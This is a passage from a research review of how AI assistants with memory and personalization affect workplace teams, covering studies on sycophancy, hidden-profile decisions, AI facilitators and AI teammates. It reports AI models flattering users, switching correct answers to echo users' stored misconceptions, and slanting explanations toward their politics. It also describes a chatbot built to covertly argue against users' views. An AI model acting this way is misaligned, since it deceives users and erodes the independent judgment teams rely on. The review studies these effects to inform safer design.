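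The memory profile summarized the student's chats and came with an instruction to personalize the answer. That instruction may matter more than the stored facts, because the full history contained the same facts and usually had a much smaller effect. Some of the increase in sycophantic replies doesn't depend on information about the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies still rose by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

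An assistant that slants its explanations towards each user's opinions could give colleagues different pictures of the world. Telling everyone that they behaved well is bad advice, but it doesn't have that effect. Jain and colleagues tested for slanted explanations by having two of the models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without the student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history made no difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer a student's politics from the chats, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

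Memory systems can also lose corrections, as in the engineer's case. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, introduce a benchmark called MIST that tests for this. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that would justify an immoral act. Later, a model answers a related question. The measure is how often an answer that was right without any history switches to the wrong one the user's view would suggest. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

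| What the model could see besides the question | Switches on moral questions | Switches on science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories extracted by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories extracted by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories extracted by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The commercial memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0 gave the model much less text than the full conversation, yet made it more sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues trace this mainly to extraction, the step that chooses what to keep, which tends to save short statements by the user and discard the assistant's replies. With Mem0, the model switched its answer on moral questions 44% of the time when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42% when it had criticized it. The rate fell to 7% only when the user had accepted the criticism, because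 there was then a retraction to store. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extraction with summaries of both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%.

Memory can also spread a correct view. When the simulated user was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, stored memories corrected 72–87% of its errors on moral questions and 38–43% on science. Memory seems to affect a model's answers more on matters of judgment than on textbook facts. This is relevant to offices because many workplace opinions, such as which customer matters most, are judgments.

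The two studies seem to disagree about OpenAI's models, because memory had no clear effect on GPT-5.1 in one and a large effect on GPT-5.2 in the other. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues' profiles covered whatever the students had discussed, while each MIST memory contained an opinion on the question that followed. The MIST case may be more realistic for a team that spends months on one launch.

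*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases where a stored belief could distort an answer that should be objective. The median failure rate was 97%. But an automated search had selected the cases because they made other models fail, so the result shows that such failures are easy to find but is weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use. A model also failed a case if any of its three answers was bad. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%, which would correspond to about one bad answer in four if all the cases were equally hard.

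### Advisors and debating partners

Knowing more about a user can also make a model more willing to challenge them. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) compared the replies nine models gave with and without a short profile of an invented user, covering traits such as age, education and personality. Another model judged which reply in each pair was more validating, more hesitant or more accepting of the user's assumptions.

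When users asked for personal advice, the reply written with a profile was more emotionally validating than the one written without it in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. If the engineer asks how to stop the lawyer from delaying the launch, she is assuming that the lawyer is the problem. This result suggests that an assistant that has a profile of her is more likely to question that assumption, and to do so kindly. When users asked who was to blame in a conflict, the profile made the replies warmer but didn't change whom the assistant blamed.

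In debates, profiles had the opposite effect. A model first argued for a position, and the user then said "I strongly disagree with your argument." The reply written with a profile was more open to the user's position in 73% of pairs. In a further test with one model, basic demographic details alone produced this effect, but the same amount of neutral text did not. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models have learned different habits for different roles, because advisors use personal details in their writing to diagnose problems, while peers use them in conversation to find common ground.

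They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of one model. Giving the defending copy a profile of its opponent didn't make it abandon its position significantly more often, but it did so more often when the opponent also based its objections on invented personal experience. An employee who argues from long experience with a client may therefore persuade an assistant more easily than a colleague who only states an objection.

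These profiles described the user but left out the user's beliefs. Together with the MIST results, this suggests that storing a user's opinions is riskier than storing facts about their job or working style, though neither study compared the two directly. Kelley and Riedl also ran the marketing experiment with 331 people, in which personalized assistants led to better plans than generic assistants did. A company that turned personalization off to prevent sycophancy might lose that benefit.

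### How agreeable chatbots affect people

A model that agrees too readily does little harm if users ignore its agreement. To test whether users ignore it, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 participants a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Participants first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence, and then saw a new set from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". A reply of 8-10-12 seems to confirm this guess, while 2-8-14 shows that it is wrong.

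| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions about which numbers to choose (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. People who used it became slightly more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong. The large fall in confidence in the first row was reasonable, since most of these people had just seen evidence against their guess. The experiment took about five minutes and had no group without a chatbot. The numbers were the only evidence people received, whereas an office assistant usually also gives reasons and facts.

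An assistant's agreement may matter more when two people already disagree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, sycophantic AI made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. If the engineer and the lawyer each took their dispute to a sycophantic assistant, both might return to work more convinced that the other was at fault.

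Batista and Griffiths also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, standard models in the same work had no effect on political attitudes, and only models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did. They also point out that the study of personal conflicts compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without any AI.

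Their own experiment did include people who made decisions without AI, and it directly measured whether people with opposite views moved apart. It covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a company will earn. For each decision, the 1,510 participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

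The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

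Their explanation is that people learned from the chatbot despite its bias. More than a third of its points went against the user's leaning, and the gap closed further in conversations where it raised more such points or stated more facts. The chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Frequent AI users' choices converged more than those of infrequent users, possibly because frequent users have learned to discount AI flattery. The rational user in Batista and Griffiths's model doesn't discount anything the chatbot says, which is one reason the model predicts so much more harm.

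A second chatbot, instructed to make users feel confident about their leaning, gave supporting points 77% of the time. With this chatbot, the gap stayed about the same as without AI, so the added sycophancy cancelled the convergence but didn't push people apart.

The ordinary chatbot ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several from 2026, and every one raised more supporting than opposing points on average. They found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. It is less clear whether users will push companies to make models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, but Batista and Griffiths report that people in the two earlier studies preferred or trusted sycophantic models more.

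People also became more confident in their decisions after using the ordinary chatbot. Colleagues could therefore end up with more similar views and more confidence in them, and a manager could again mistake ten confident answers for ten independent opinions.

### Effects over days and weeks

The participants in those experiments talked to a chatbot for minutes, and it kept no memory of them afterwards. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reproducing the full loop. In that study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier sessions in one group, a profile based on a questionnaire in another, and no personal information in a third.

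People noticed the personalization, but it changed little. In all three groups, they felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed. In a final test, people with a personalized chatbot were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. There were some weaker signs that memory had an effect. People whose chatbot had memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details in their messages grew faster from day to day. If that pattern is real, a chatbot with memory gradually gets more to remember. Akbulut and colleagues don't report whether anyone's opinions became stronger or more extreme, so their mostly null results don't rule out the loop.

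A much longer experiment tested whether a chatbot could gradually change what its users think. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 US voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

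This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. That is equivalent to a shift of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, which is too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved a separate group by 21 points.

Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the people who were meant to hear the hidden arguments never did. Even among those who did, views shifted by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, far less than after the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many of these arguments as people with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. Users rated this version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

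These results are reassuring about covert steering by an AI company, but reinforcement works differently. The chatbot in this study argued against its users, who had reason to resist, while an agreeable assistant tells people what they already believe. However, someone who already holds a view strongly has little room to move further. The subject would also come up far more often at work, where a team preparing for a launch may discuss it with their assistants every day. Velez and colleagues found larger effects when conversations had a set subject. In an earlier part of the study, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. A version that presented social media favorably moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

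### When agreement separates colleagues

Agreeing with each user separates colleagues only if they start from different views. One way to see this is to write

gap after using AI = g × gap before

where g shows how much assistants widen or narrow the gap between two people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, g was about 0.79 for the ordinary chatbot and about 0.97 for the more sycophantic one. Assistants would push people apart only if g were above 1, and even then a gap of zero would stay zero.

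If all ten colleagues think a June launch is realistic, ten agreeable assistants will leave them just as united and perhaps more confident. In the earlier example, the colleagues also began with identical beliefs, but they gave different best guesses, and the assistants treated each guess as a settled view. A small difference in what people tell their assistants could therefore be enough to split a team.

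Views usually differ more between departments. Engineers tend to hear about technical progress and lawyers about legal obstacles, so their assistants would have different views to agree with. But none of these experiments measured whether coworkers' views move apart. The participants were students, voters and online volunteers, and nobody tracked the gap between two people whose assistants remembered them. The closest evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's result, which suggests that views converge, at least in short conversations without memory.

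Colleagues can also misunderstand one another without the gap between them widening, as when members of the launch team used "launch" to mean different dates. A generic assistant might have had to ask what the word meant. An assistant that has learned each user's meaning will answer without asking, and the difference will remain.

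## What private AI use does to the knowledge a team holds in common

Suppose the salesperson at the medical device company wants to know how long Brazil's regulator takes to approve a new device. A year ago he would have asked the lawyer. Now he asks his assistant, which gives him an accurate answer in a few seconds. But his question would have told the lawyer that the sales team was making plans for Brazil, and she would have told him that the company hasn't applied for approval there.

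When someone asks an AI assistant a question in a private session instead of asking a colleague, the colleague doesn't learn from the exchange. Colleagues can therefore end up working from different premises even if every answer they get is correct and no assistant is sycophantic.

Most assistants encourage private questions because developers built them for one person at a time. Chen, Lu and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) and found that assistants' memory, permissions and personalization often still assume a single user. The standard format for feeding a conversation to a model has only one role for human input, so it doesn't distinguish a salesperson's messages from a lawyer's.

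### How often AI replaces a colleague

In October 2026, Harvard Business Review published a survey by Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues of more than a thousand desk workers in about 20 industries. The workers seemed to trust each other less and be less able to coordinate the more they turned to AI instead of a teammate, according to *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026), which puts the drop at 20% or more.

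The result is a correlation, so "drop" may be too strong a word. An employee who already distrusts her colleagues has more reason to ask an assistant, as does one whose teammates are asleep in another time zone. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that AI use damages trust.

SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives more figures from what appears to be the same survey. In it, 83% of workers said they use AI instead of a teammate to look something up quickly, and 37% said it replaces some of their everyday chats or check-ins. Only 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues, but 49% said teammates come to them less often because they ask AI first. Both figures could be right, since if two members of a ten-person team stop asking questions, all eight of the others may notice. One manager at a building materials company said, "No one really asks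 me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot."

In 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran a much larger survey, covering about 48,000 people in 47 countries. *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* reports that half of the employees said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, though they could be doing so once a month or all day. But most of the frequent AI users Gallup surveyed said collaboration hadn't changed. Perhaps people notice more readily when colleagues stop asking them for help than when they themselves stop asking.

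Employees have a good reason to work alone with AI, since people who did so in *The Cybernetic Teammate* performed as well as pairs without AI. But that experiment lasted one day, and a team's shared knowledge probably takes much longer to decline.

### Knowing who knows what

Transactive memory, a group's shared awareness of who knows what, works like a directory. The engineer doesn't need to learn Brazilian device law if she knows that the lawyer knows it. A team can then hold far more knowledge than any one member, as long as people can find it. If exactly one of an employee's nine colleagues knows the answer to a question, she has to ask five people on average without a directory, and only one with a good directory.

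People keep this directory up to date mostly by using it. When the salesperson asks the lawyer about Brazil, he confirms that she deals with regulators, and she learns to tell him when something changes there. If he asks an assistant instead, neither learns anything about the other. This does little harm when the question has a textbook answer, but some answers only the lawyer could know, such as what a regulator told her on the phone last week. A new employee who has asked an assistant about everything else may not know to ask her.

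An assistant could also improve the directory. If it bases an answer on a memo the lawyer wrote and names her, the salesperson learns whom to ask next time. This works only for knowledge that somebody has written down.

Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis simulated how losses of this kind might build up over five years in *AI-human learning systems* (2025). Their model, which builds on earlier work with software engineering teams, tracks individual knowledge, the team's collective knowledge and the AI's knowledge. Individual and collective learning depend on each other, and the team gradually forgets what it doesn't relearn. In the simulation, AI makes people better at their own jobs, but they become so specialized that they struggle to discuss their work with one another.

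The McCombs School of Business article *AI* reports that, with typical settings, the simulated team became 12.5 times as productive as it was at the start. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was only three times its starting level. But the team had started to forget common knowledge faster than it gained it after five weeks. For almost five months, a manager who looked only at output would have seen steady improvement while the team's common knowledge was shrinking.

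A much simpler calculation shows how such a delay can arise. Suppose that each week a team adds 10 units of common knowledge through conversation and forgets 5% of its stock. The stock will settle at 200 units, because 5% of 200 is 10. Now suppose AI halves conversation, so the team adds only 5 units a week. Any gains in individual speed arrive at once, but the stock falls slowly toward its new level of 100. It will still be about 150 after three months and won't get close to 100 for about a year.

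The 12.5 and the decline that followed come from the simulation's assumptions, not from measurements of real teams. Different assumptions about how much AI reduces conversation, or how fast teams forget, would change both. The result is a reason to watch collective knowledge, but it is not a forecast that AI will leave teams worse off than before, because even after its decline the simulated team was three times as productive as when it began.

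### Facts that only one person holds

A directory helps when someone knows what to ask. In many meetings nobody does, because each member knows something without realizing that it matters to the others. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus created the hidden-profile task in 1985 to study this. In the task, a group must choose between several options, and its members can identify the best one only by combining the facts they each hold.

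Suppose the engineer, the salesperson and the lawyer have to choose a supplier for the device's sensors, and every advantage counts equally. Supplier A has four advantages, which all three of them know. Supplier B has six, but each person knows a different two.

| | Known advantages of Supplier A | Known advantages of Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 | 2 |
| Salesperson | 4 | 2 |
| Lawyer | 4 | 2 |
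| All three together | 4 | 6 |

Each person prefers Supplier A, so a vote would be unanimous and wrong. Discussion can fix this, but facts that everyone knows tend to come up more often because more people can mention them. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 78% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 40% chance. On average, the group will hear about three advantages of Supplier A and only two or three of Supplier B. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further toward Supplier A.

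Sharing some of the missing facts may not be enough. If each person mentions one of their two private facts, everyone will then know four advantages of Supplier B. That only matches Supplier A's four, so nobody has a strong reason to abandon their first choice.

Now suppose each of them consults a private assistant before the meeting and tells it what they know. Each assistant counts four advantages against two and recommends Supplier A, which is the best advice its user's facts allow, given without error or flattery. The three people, who were already leaning towards Supplier A, now arrive with a reasoned recommendation for it and discover that they all agree, so they have less reason than before to keep talking.

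An assistant with permission to search everyone's files might find all six advantages and recommend Supplier B before the meeting, but only if the three colleagues had written their facts down.

### An AI that manages the discussion

An assistant can also help a group with a hidden profile without knowing any of the facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 138 groups of three people. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the best candidate had the most ratings of exceptional. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two that the others didn't. Members discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes, then voted separately, and earned a bonus if all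 three chose the best candidate.

A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, each member had an AI that read the group's chat and messaged that member privately. Each remaining group had a single AI whose messages all its members saw. Córdova and colleagues had products such as Claude Tag in mind for this last version.

The AI managed the conversation but didn't supply answers. It saw only the candidate ratings that people mentioned in the chat, and it wasn't told which candidate was best. Whenever someone wrote a message, one copy of GPT-5 scored how much the group would benefit from a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, another copy wrote that summary, nudge or argument.

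| | No AI | A private AI for each member | One AI for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Private facts about the best candidate that came up, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of facts everyone already had, compared with no AI | | 52% less | 38% less (not significant) |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, compared with no AI | | 57% more | 59% more |

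Both the shared AI and the private AIs raised the number of successful groups from 15 of 46 to 26 of 46. Groups with a shared AI revealed significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without AI. Groups with private AIs didn't, but they spent less of their discussion repeating what everybody knew. The differences between the two AI versions weren't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a shared AI is better at drawing out private facts.

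Some of the improvement may have come from agreement rather than better information. A group counted as a failure if two members chose the best candidate and the third did not, and groups with either version of the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for someone. Córdova and colleagues also looked at groups in which all three members had seen enough evidence by the end of the discussion to identify the best candidate. Of these, 6 of the 15 groups without AI still failed, compared with 2 of the 12 with private AIs and 6 of the 19 with a shared AI. These numbers are small, but they suggest that members need to act on the facts they hear as well as pool them.

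The private AIs in this experiment followed the group's conversation and sent their users back into it, whereas the salesperson's assistant gave him a reason not to start one. The 56.5% figure is therefore evidence for private help during a discussion, but it doesn't show that private questions are harmless when they replace discussion.

The shared AI also had an advantage that few workplace assistants would have. Its instructions listed which attributes, such as teaching or funding, each member had private information about, though not the ratings themselves. Each private AI's instructions covered only its own user's private attributes. In a real company, somebody would have to compile the full list of who knows what and keep it up to date.

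An earlier experiment with a harder task was less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for an international sporting event. Groups received either no help, a short message encouraging them to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as a facilitator. Groups with GPT-4o shared more information, mainly because their least active members took part more. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

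One likely reason is how the researchers distributed the facts. In the sporting event task, every member's own facts favored the same wrong city, as in the supplier example. In Córdova and colleagues' task, each member's facts favored a different candidate, so one of the three initially leaned towards the right one and the group had something to argue about. The facilitators also differed. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed one, and it wasn't instructed to argue against a consensus. Alsobay and colleagues conclude that a substantial but partial increase in sharing wasn't enough. The same happens in the supplier example when each colleague mentions only one private advantage of Supplier B.

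In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, people rated the shared AI higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions. Some people with a private AI disliked that their teammates were getting different messages. The groups were all made up of strangers who met once, so they didn't already know who knew what. Colleagues who know one another's specialties might need less help, or they might have settled habits about who speaks and who gets listened to.

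### One hundred minutes with private assistants

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes how teams used private assistants under pressure. Three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce a research paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot however they liked, and a silent observer sat with each team.

The teams produced text faster than they could read it. Observers logged 33 uses of AI and tried to record what the team did with each result. They recorded that the teams accepted one and modified five, but recorded no decision for the other 27. People may have judged those 27 privately, or a busy observer may have missed the decision. Either way, the teams as a whole never visibly decided to rely on them.

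Reading is a bigger burden for a team than for an individual. If four people each write two pages, each has six pages of teammates' writing to read. If assistants let everyone write ten pages in the same time, that rises to thirty. People can ask their assistants to summarize the thirty pages, but then each person will have read a different summary.

Private sessions also produced work that teammates couldn't follow. One team's summary of its hypotheses, drafted with Claude, was full of acronyms nobody else understood. In another team, one person combined everyone's results using their own judgment. A participant wrote that AI is "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". Two of the three teams changed course during the session, one by switching to simpler prompts and the other by designing its experiment without AI. Afterwards, the teams wanted to work through the stages together rather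 than in parallel, and some wanted ways to share their AI sessions, but none asked for a better model.

The sprint had no teams without AI and none with more time, so it can't show whether private assistants caused these problems. Four people who divide a paper among themselves and have 100 minutes to write it would probably struggle to read one another's work even without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee offer only as a hypothesis that private sessions could weaken a team's knowledge of who knows what. Their observations are most useful for suggesting what to examine, such as whether a team ever decides together to accept an AI's result.

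### When the AI is a member of the team

Putting the AI in the group's conversation lets everyone see its answers, but it can also change how people treat one another. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon and colleagues had 33 groups of undergraduates decide by text chat whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and sixteen had two students and an AI with the persona of a teammate. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the results in detail.

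The AI talked more than either student in all sixteen of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than theirs. Students in those groups contributed as many new ideas as students in all-human groups, but they picked up on their teammates' contributions about a third less, and their teammates picked up on theirs about a third less. They felt that voice and influence were less equally shared, and weaker evidence suggested that they felt less belonging. The difference was there from the start of the conversation and didn't grow.

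If this happens at work, it would matter for hidden profiles, because a private fact helps a group only when somebody responds to it. However, the AI groups had two students and the all-human groups had three, so students in the AI groups also had fewer people to respond to. The AI also did nothing to manage the discussion, unlike the one in Córdova and colleagues' experiment. Comparing groups of three students with and without an added AI would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of losing a person.

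Two other experiments found similar differences. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people in teams with an AI communicated less often and more briefly than people in human-only teams. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomized trial with undergraduates, teams with an AI member reported less mutual learning than human-only teams.

The effect of an AI teammate may depend on its role and change over time. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 student teams work with an AI teammate in weekly sessions over five weeks. The AI wrote only about 30% of the messages. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement, and in eight it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions. Students rated the inclusive AI as less helpful than the challenging one in every session. Yet the teams with the inclusive AI started with lower ratings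 for how well members combined ideas and dealt with disagreements, and finished with higher ones than the other teams.

A company that tried both versions for a week and kept the one employees found more helpful would have chosen the challenging AI. But these ratings measure how well students thought they had collaborated, not how well they decided. The study also had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether the disadvantage found in the climber experiment fades as people get used to an AI.

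### When an AI gives a team common language

Contact with an AI can also bring teammates' language and attention closer together. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, call this influence a "social forcefield" and report two experiments on it.

In one experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. For half of them, the researchers had told ChatGPT to sound warm and empathic, and for the rest to sound formal and follow company guidelines. Afterwards, each person talked face to face with an interviewer about how a customer service team should handle complaints. The average utterance contained more words that matched the person's own version of ChatGPT (3.00) than words that matched the other version (2.79). The difference is small, about one extra word in every five utterances, but it appeared in conversation with another person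 after people had stopped using ChatGPT.

In the other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked together on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. At fixed times, they heard recorded messages from an AI "Puzzle Master". Its hints were either helpful or useless, and its voice sounded either human or robotic. Teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned, and they often adopted its names for things. This happened even though 77% of participants didn't see the AI as part of the team.

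Members then answered questions about how far they agreed on strategy, which the researchers used to measure their shared mental models, or common understanding of the task. Teams with helpful hints showed a consistent level of agreement. Teams with useless hints agreed less if the voice sounded human and more if it sounded robotic. The teams with useless hints in a robotic voice also used language that suggested the strongest bonds between members. Riedl and colleagues think the humans came together because an obviously artificial and unhelpful voice was easy to treat as an outsider.

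Each of the four conditions had only five teams, so one or two unusual teams could have produced that pattern. The evidence on language and attention is stronger, because it comes from comparing the same teams' conversations just after the AI mentioned something and at other times.

The studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the climber experiment. Teammates can start using the same words as an AI while responding less to each other. Everyone on a puzzle team also heard the same messages at the same moment, which gave them a common reference point that ten private assistants wouldn't provide. In the customer service experiment, a difference in instructions was enough to leave people with different words for the same job, and assistants that adapt to each user could have the same effect on colleagues.

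A shared assistant is more likely to give a team one vocabulary, but members can still mean different things by the same words. Teams that rate their own agreement, as the puzzle teams did on strategy, can miss these differences. The launch team would also have rated its agreement highly, since all ten members had agreed on 1 June.

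## Which risk is larger for which kind of work

The launch team can fail because its members all make the same mistake or because they each answer a different question. Which failure does more harm depends on how heavily the members rely on the assistant and how the team uses their answers.

### A simple calculation with both risks

The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It returns to the ten colleagues who all give the same assistant a reliance weight of w. The squared error of their average is

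w²m + (1 − w)²g

Here m is the assistant's squared error, and g is the squared error of the group's average without AI. As before, each colleague alone has a squared error of 1, and g is 0.28. In the earlier version, m was also 1. Now suppose m is 0.3, so the assistant is far more accurate than any one colleague and almost as accurate as the average of all ten.

| Reliance weight (w) | One person's squared error | Group's squared error | Squared disagreement between two members |
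|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.280 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.176 | 0.90 |
| 0.48 (best for the group) | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.43 |
| 0.77 (best for each person) | 0.23 | 0.192 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 |

Both best weights are higher than before because the assistant is more accurate, but the group's (0.48) is still well below each person's (0.77). If everyone uses their own best weight, the group's squared error is 0.192, a third higher than its minimum. The group still does better than it did without the assistant, as it would for any w below about 0.97.

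As w rises, disagreement between colleagues shrinks much faster than the error of their average. If two unaided colleagues each have an average squared error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average squared disagreement is 1.6 (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2). With the assistant, it becomes 1.6(1 − w)². If an error of 1 means ten weeks, as in the earlier example, raising w from 0 to 0.77 cuts the typical gap between two colleagues' forecasts from 12.6 weeks to 2.9, but cuts the typical error of the group's average only from 5.3 weeks to 4.4. A manager who had learned to judge the team's accuracy by how much its members disagree would now expect an error of little more than a week.

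### What personalization changes

An assistant that repeats its user's view has the same effect on the forecast as a w of 0. Mixing someone's opinion with a copy of it leaves it unchanged, so the group's error stays at 0.28 and the disagreement at 1.6. But everyone now feels surer, because they think they have consulted a second source.

Most sycophancy is only partial. Suppose half of the assistant's answer repeats the user's view and half comes from the base model. A colleague who gives the answer a weight of 0.77 then effectively gives the base model a weight of about 0.38. This raises each person's squared error from 0.23 to 0.42 but lowers the group's from 0.192 to 0.150. A somewhat sycophantic assistant could therefore accidentally improve a team's average forecast while making each member's own forecast worse. That is a poor reason to want one, since a team can rely less on its assistant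 without also making people overconfident. The benefit also disappears whenever the company acts on one person's forecast.

When users have no view on a question, they may all adopt the base model's answer. Suppose ten colleagues are estimating a launch date, which depends on when the product is finished and how long approval takes. Each has an opinion about the product, which their assistant repeats. None has an opinion about approval, so all ten use the assistant's figure. If errors in the two parts are unrelated, the squared error of the group's average is 0.58, of which 0.28 comes from the product estimate and 0.30 from the approval estimate.

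Two colleagues' forecasts would still differ by 12.6 weeks, entirely because of the product. Their manager might take this disagreement as a sign that the team was thinking independently, even though nobody had questioned the approval figure. Personalization can therefore make colleagues' answers differ on subjects they know but leave them with the same errors on subjects they don't.

### What the calculation assumes

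The most important assumption is that the assistant's errors are independent of people's. If they are correlated, the group's squared error has an extra term, 2w(1 − w)k, where k is the average product of the assistant's error and a colleague's error. With a correlation of 0.4, the group's lowest possible squared error rises from 0.145 to 0.254, barely below the 0.28 it would have without AI. Each person's best weight rises to 0.91, and if everyone uses that weight, the group's error is 0.286, so the assistant makes the team slightly worse even though each member is still choosing sensibly. Spiro's evidence that models inherit human biases is weak, but if he is right, this case is more realistic than the one with independent errors.

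Above a correlation of about 0.55, each colleague in this example would do best by copying the assistant outright, because their own view no longer corrects its mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a similar cut-off for yes-or-no decisions that combine a person's answer with an AI's according to how confident each is. This result doesn't cover discussions in which people and an AI work out a new answer together. The paper also cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI combined beat the better of the two alone in only 30% of cases.

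The calculation also assumes that people trust the assistant equally on every question. Someone who can tell when it is likely to be wrong, as the medical trainees sometimes could, will do better than the figures in the table. The calculation treats g as fixed, although the colleagues' own judgment could get worse if they stop talking to one another. It also assumes that all ten colleagues are answering the same question and that someone averages their answers, which is true of only some kinds of work.

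| Kind of work | What the team needs | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates and votes | Errors that cancel | Monoculture |
| Checking for errors | At least one person who notices | Monoculture |
| Coordination | The same premises | Fragmentation |
| Pooling scattered facts | People who mention what only they know | Fragmentation |
| Search for new options | Different starting points, then sharing | Monoculture at first, fragmentation later |

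### Estimates, votes and checks

Monoculture is the larger risk for estimates and votes, because combining people's answers improves accuracy only when their errors differ. Fragmentation can also ruin an average, as it did when members of the launch team meant different things by "launch". A single written definition often prevents this, but it won't correct a model's error about regulators.

Variety matters less when a problem has a technical solution that most people can't find. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes research showing that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems. If one assistant can reliably calculate the stress on a hinge and nobody in the office can, the company should let everyone use it.

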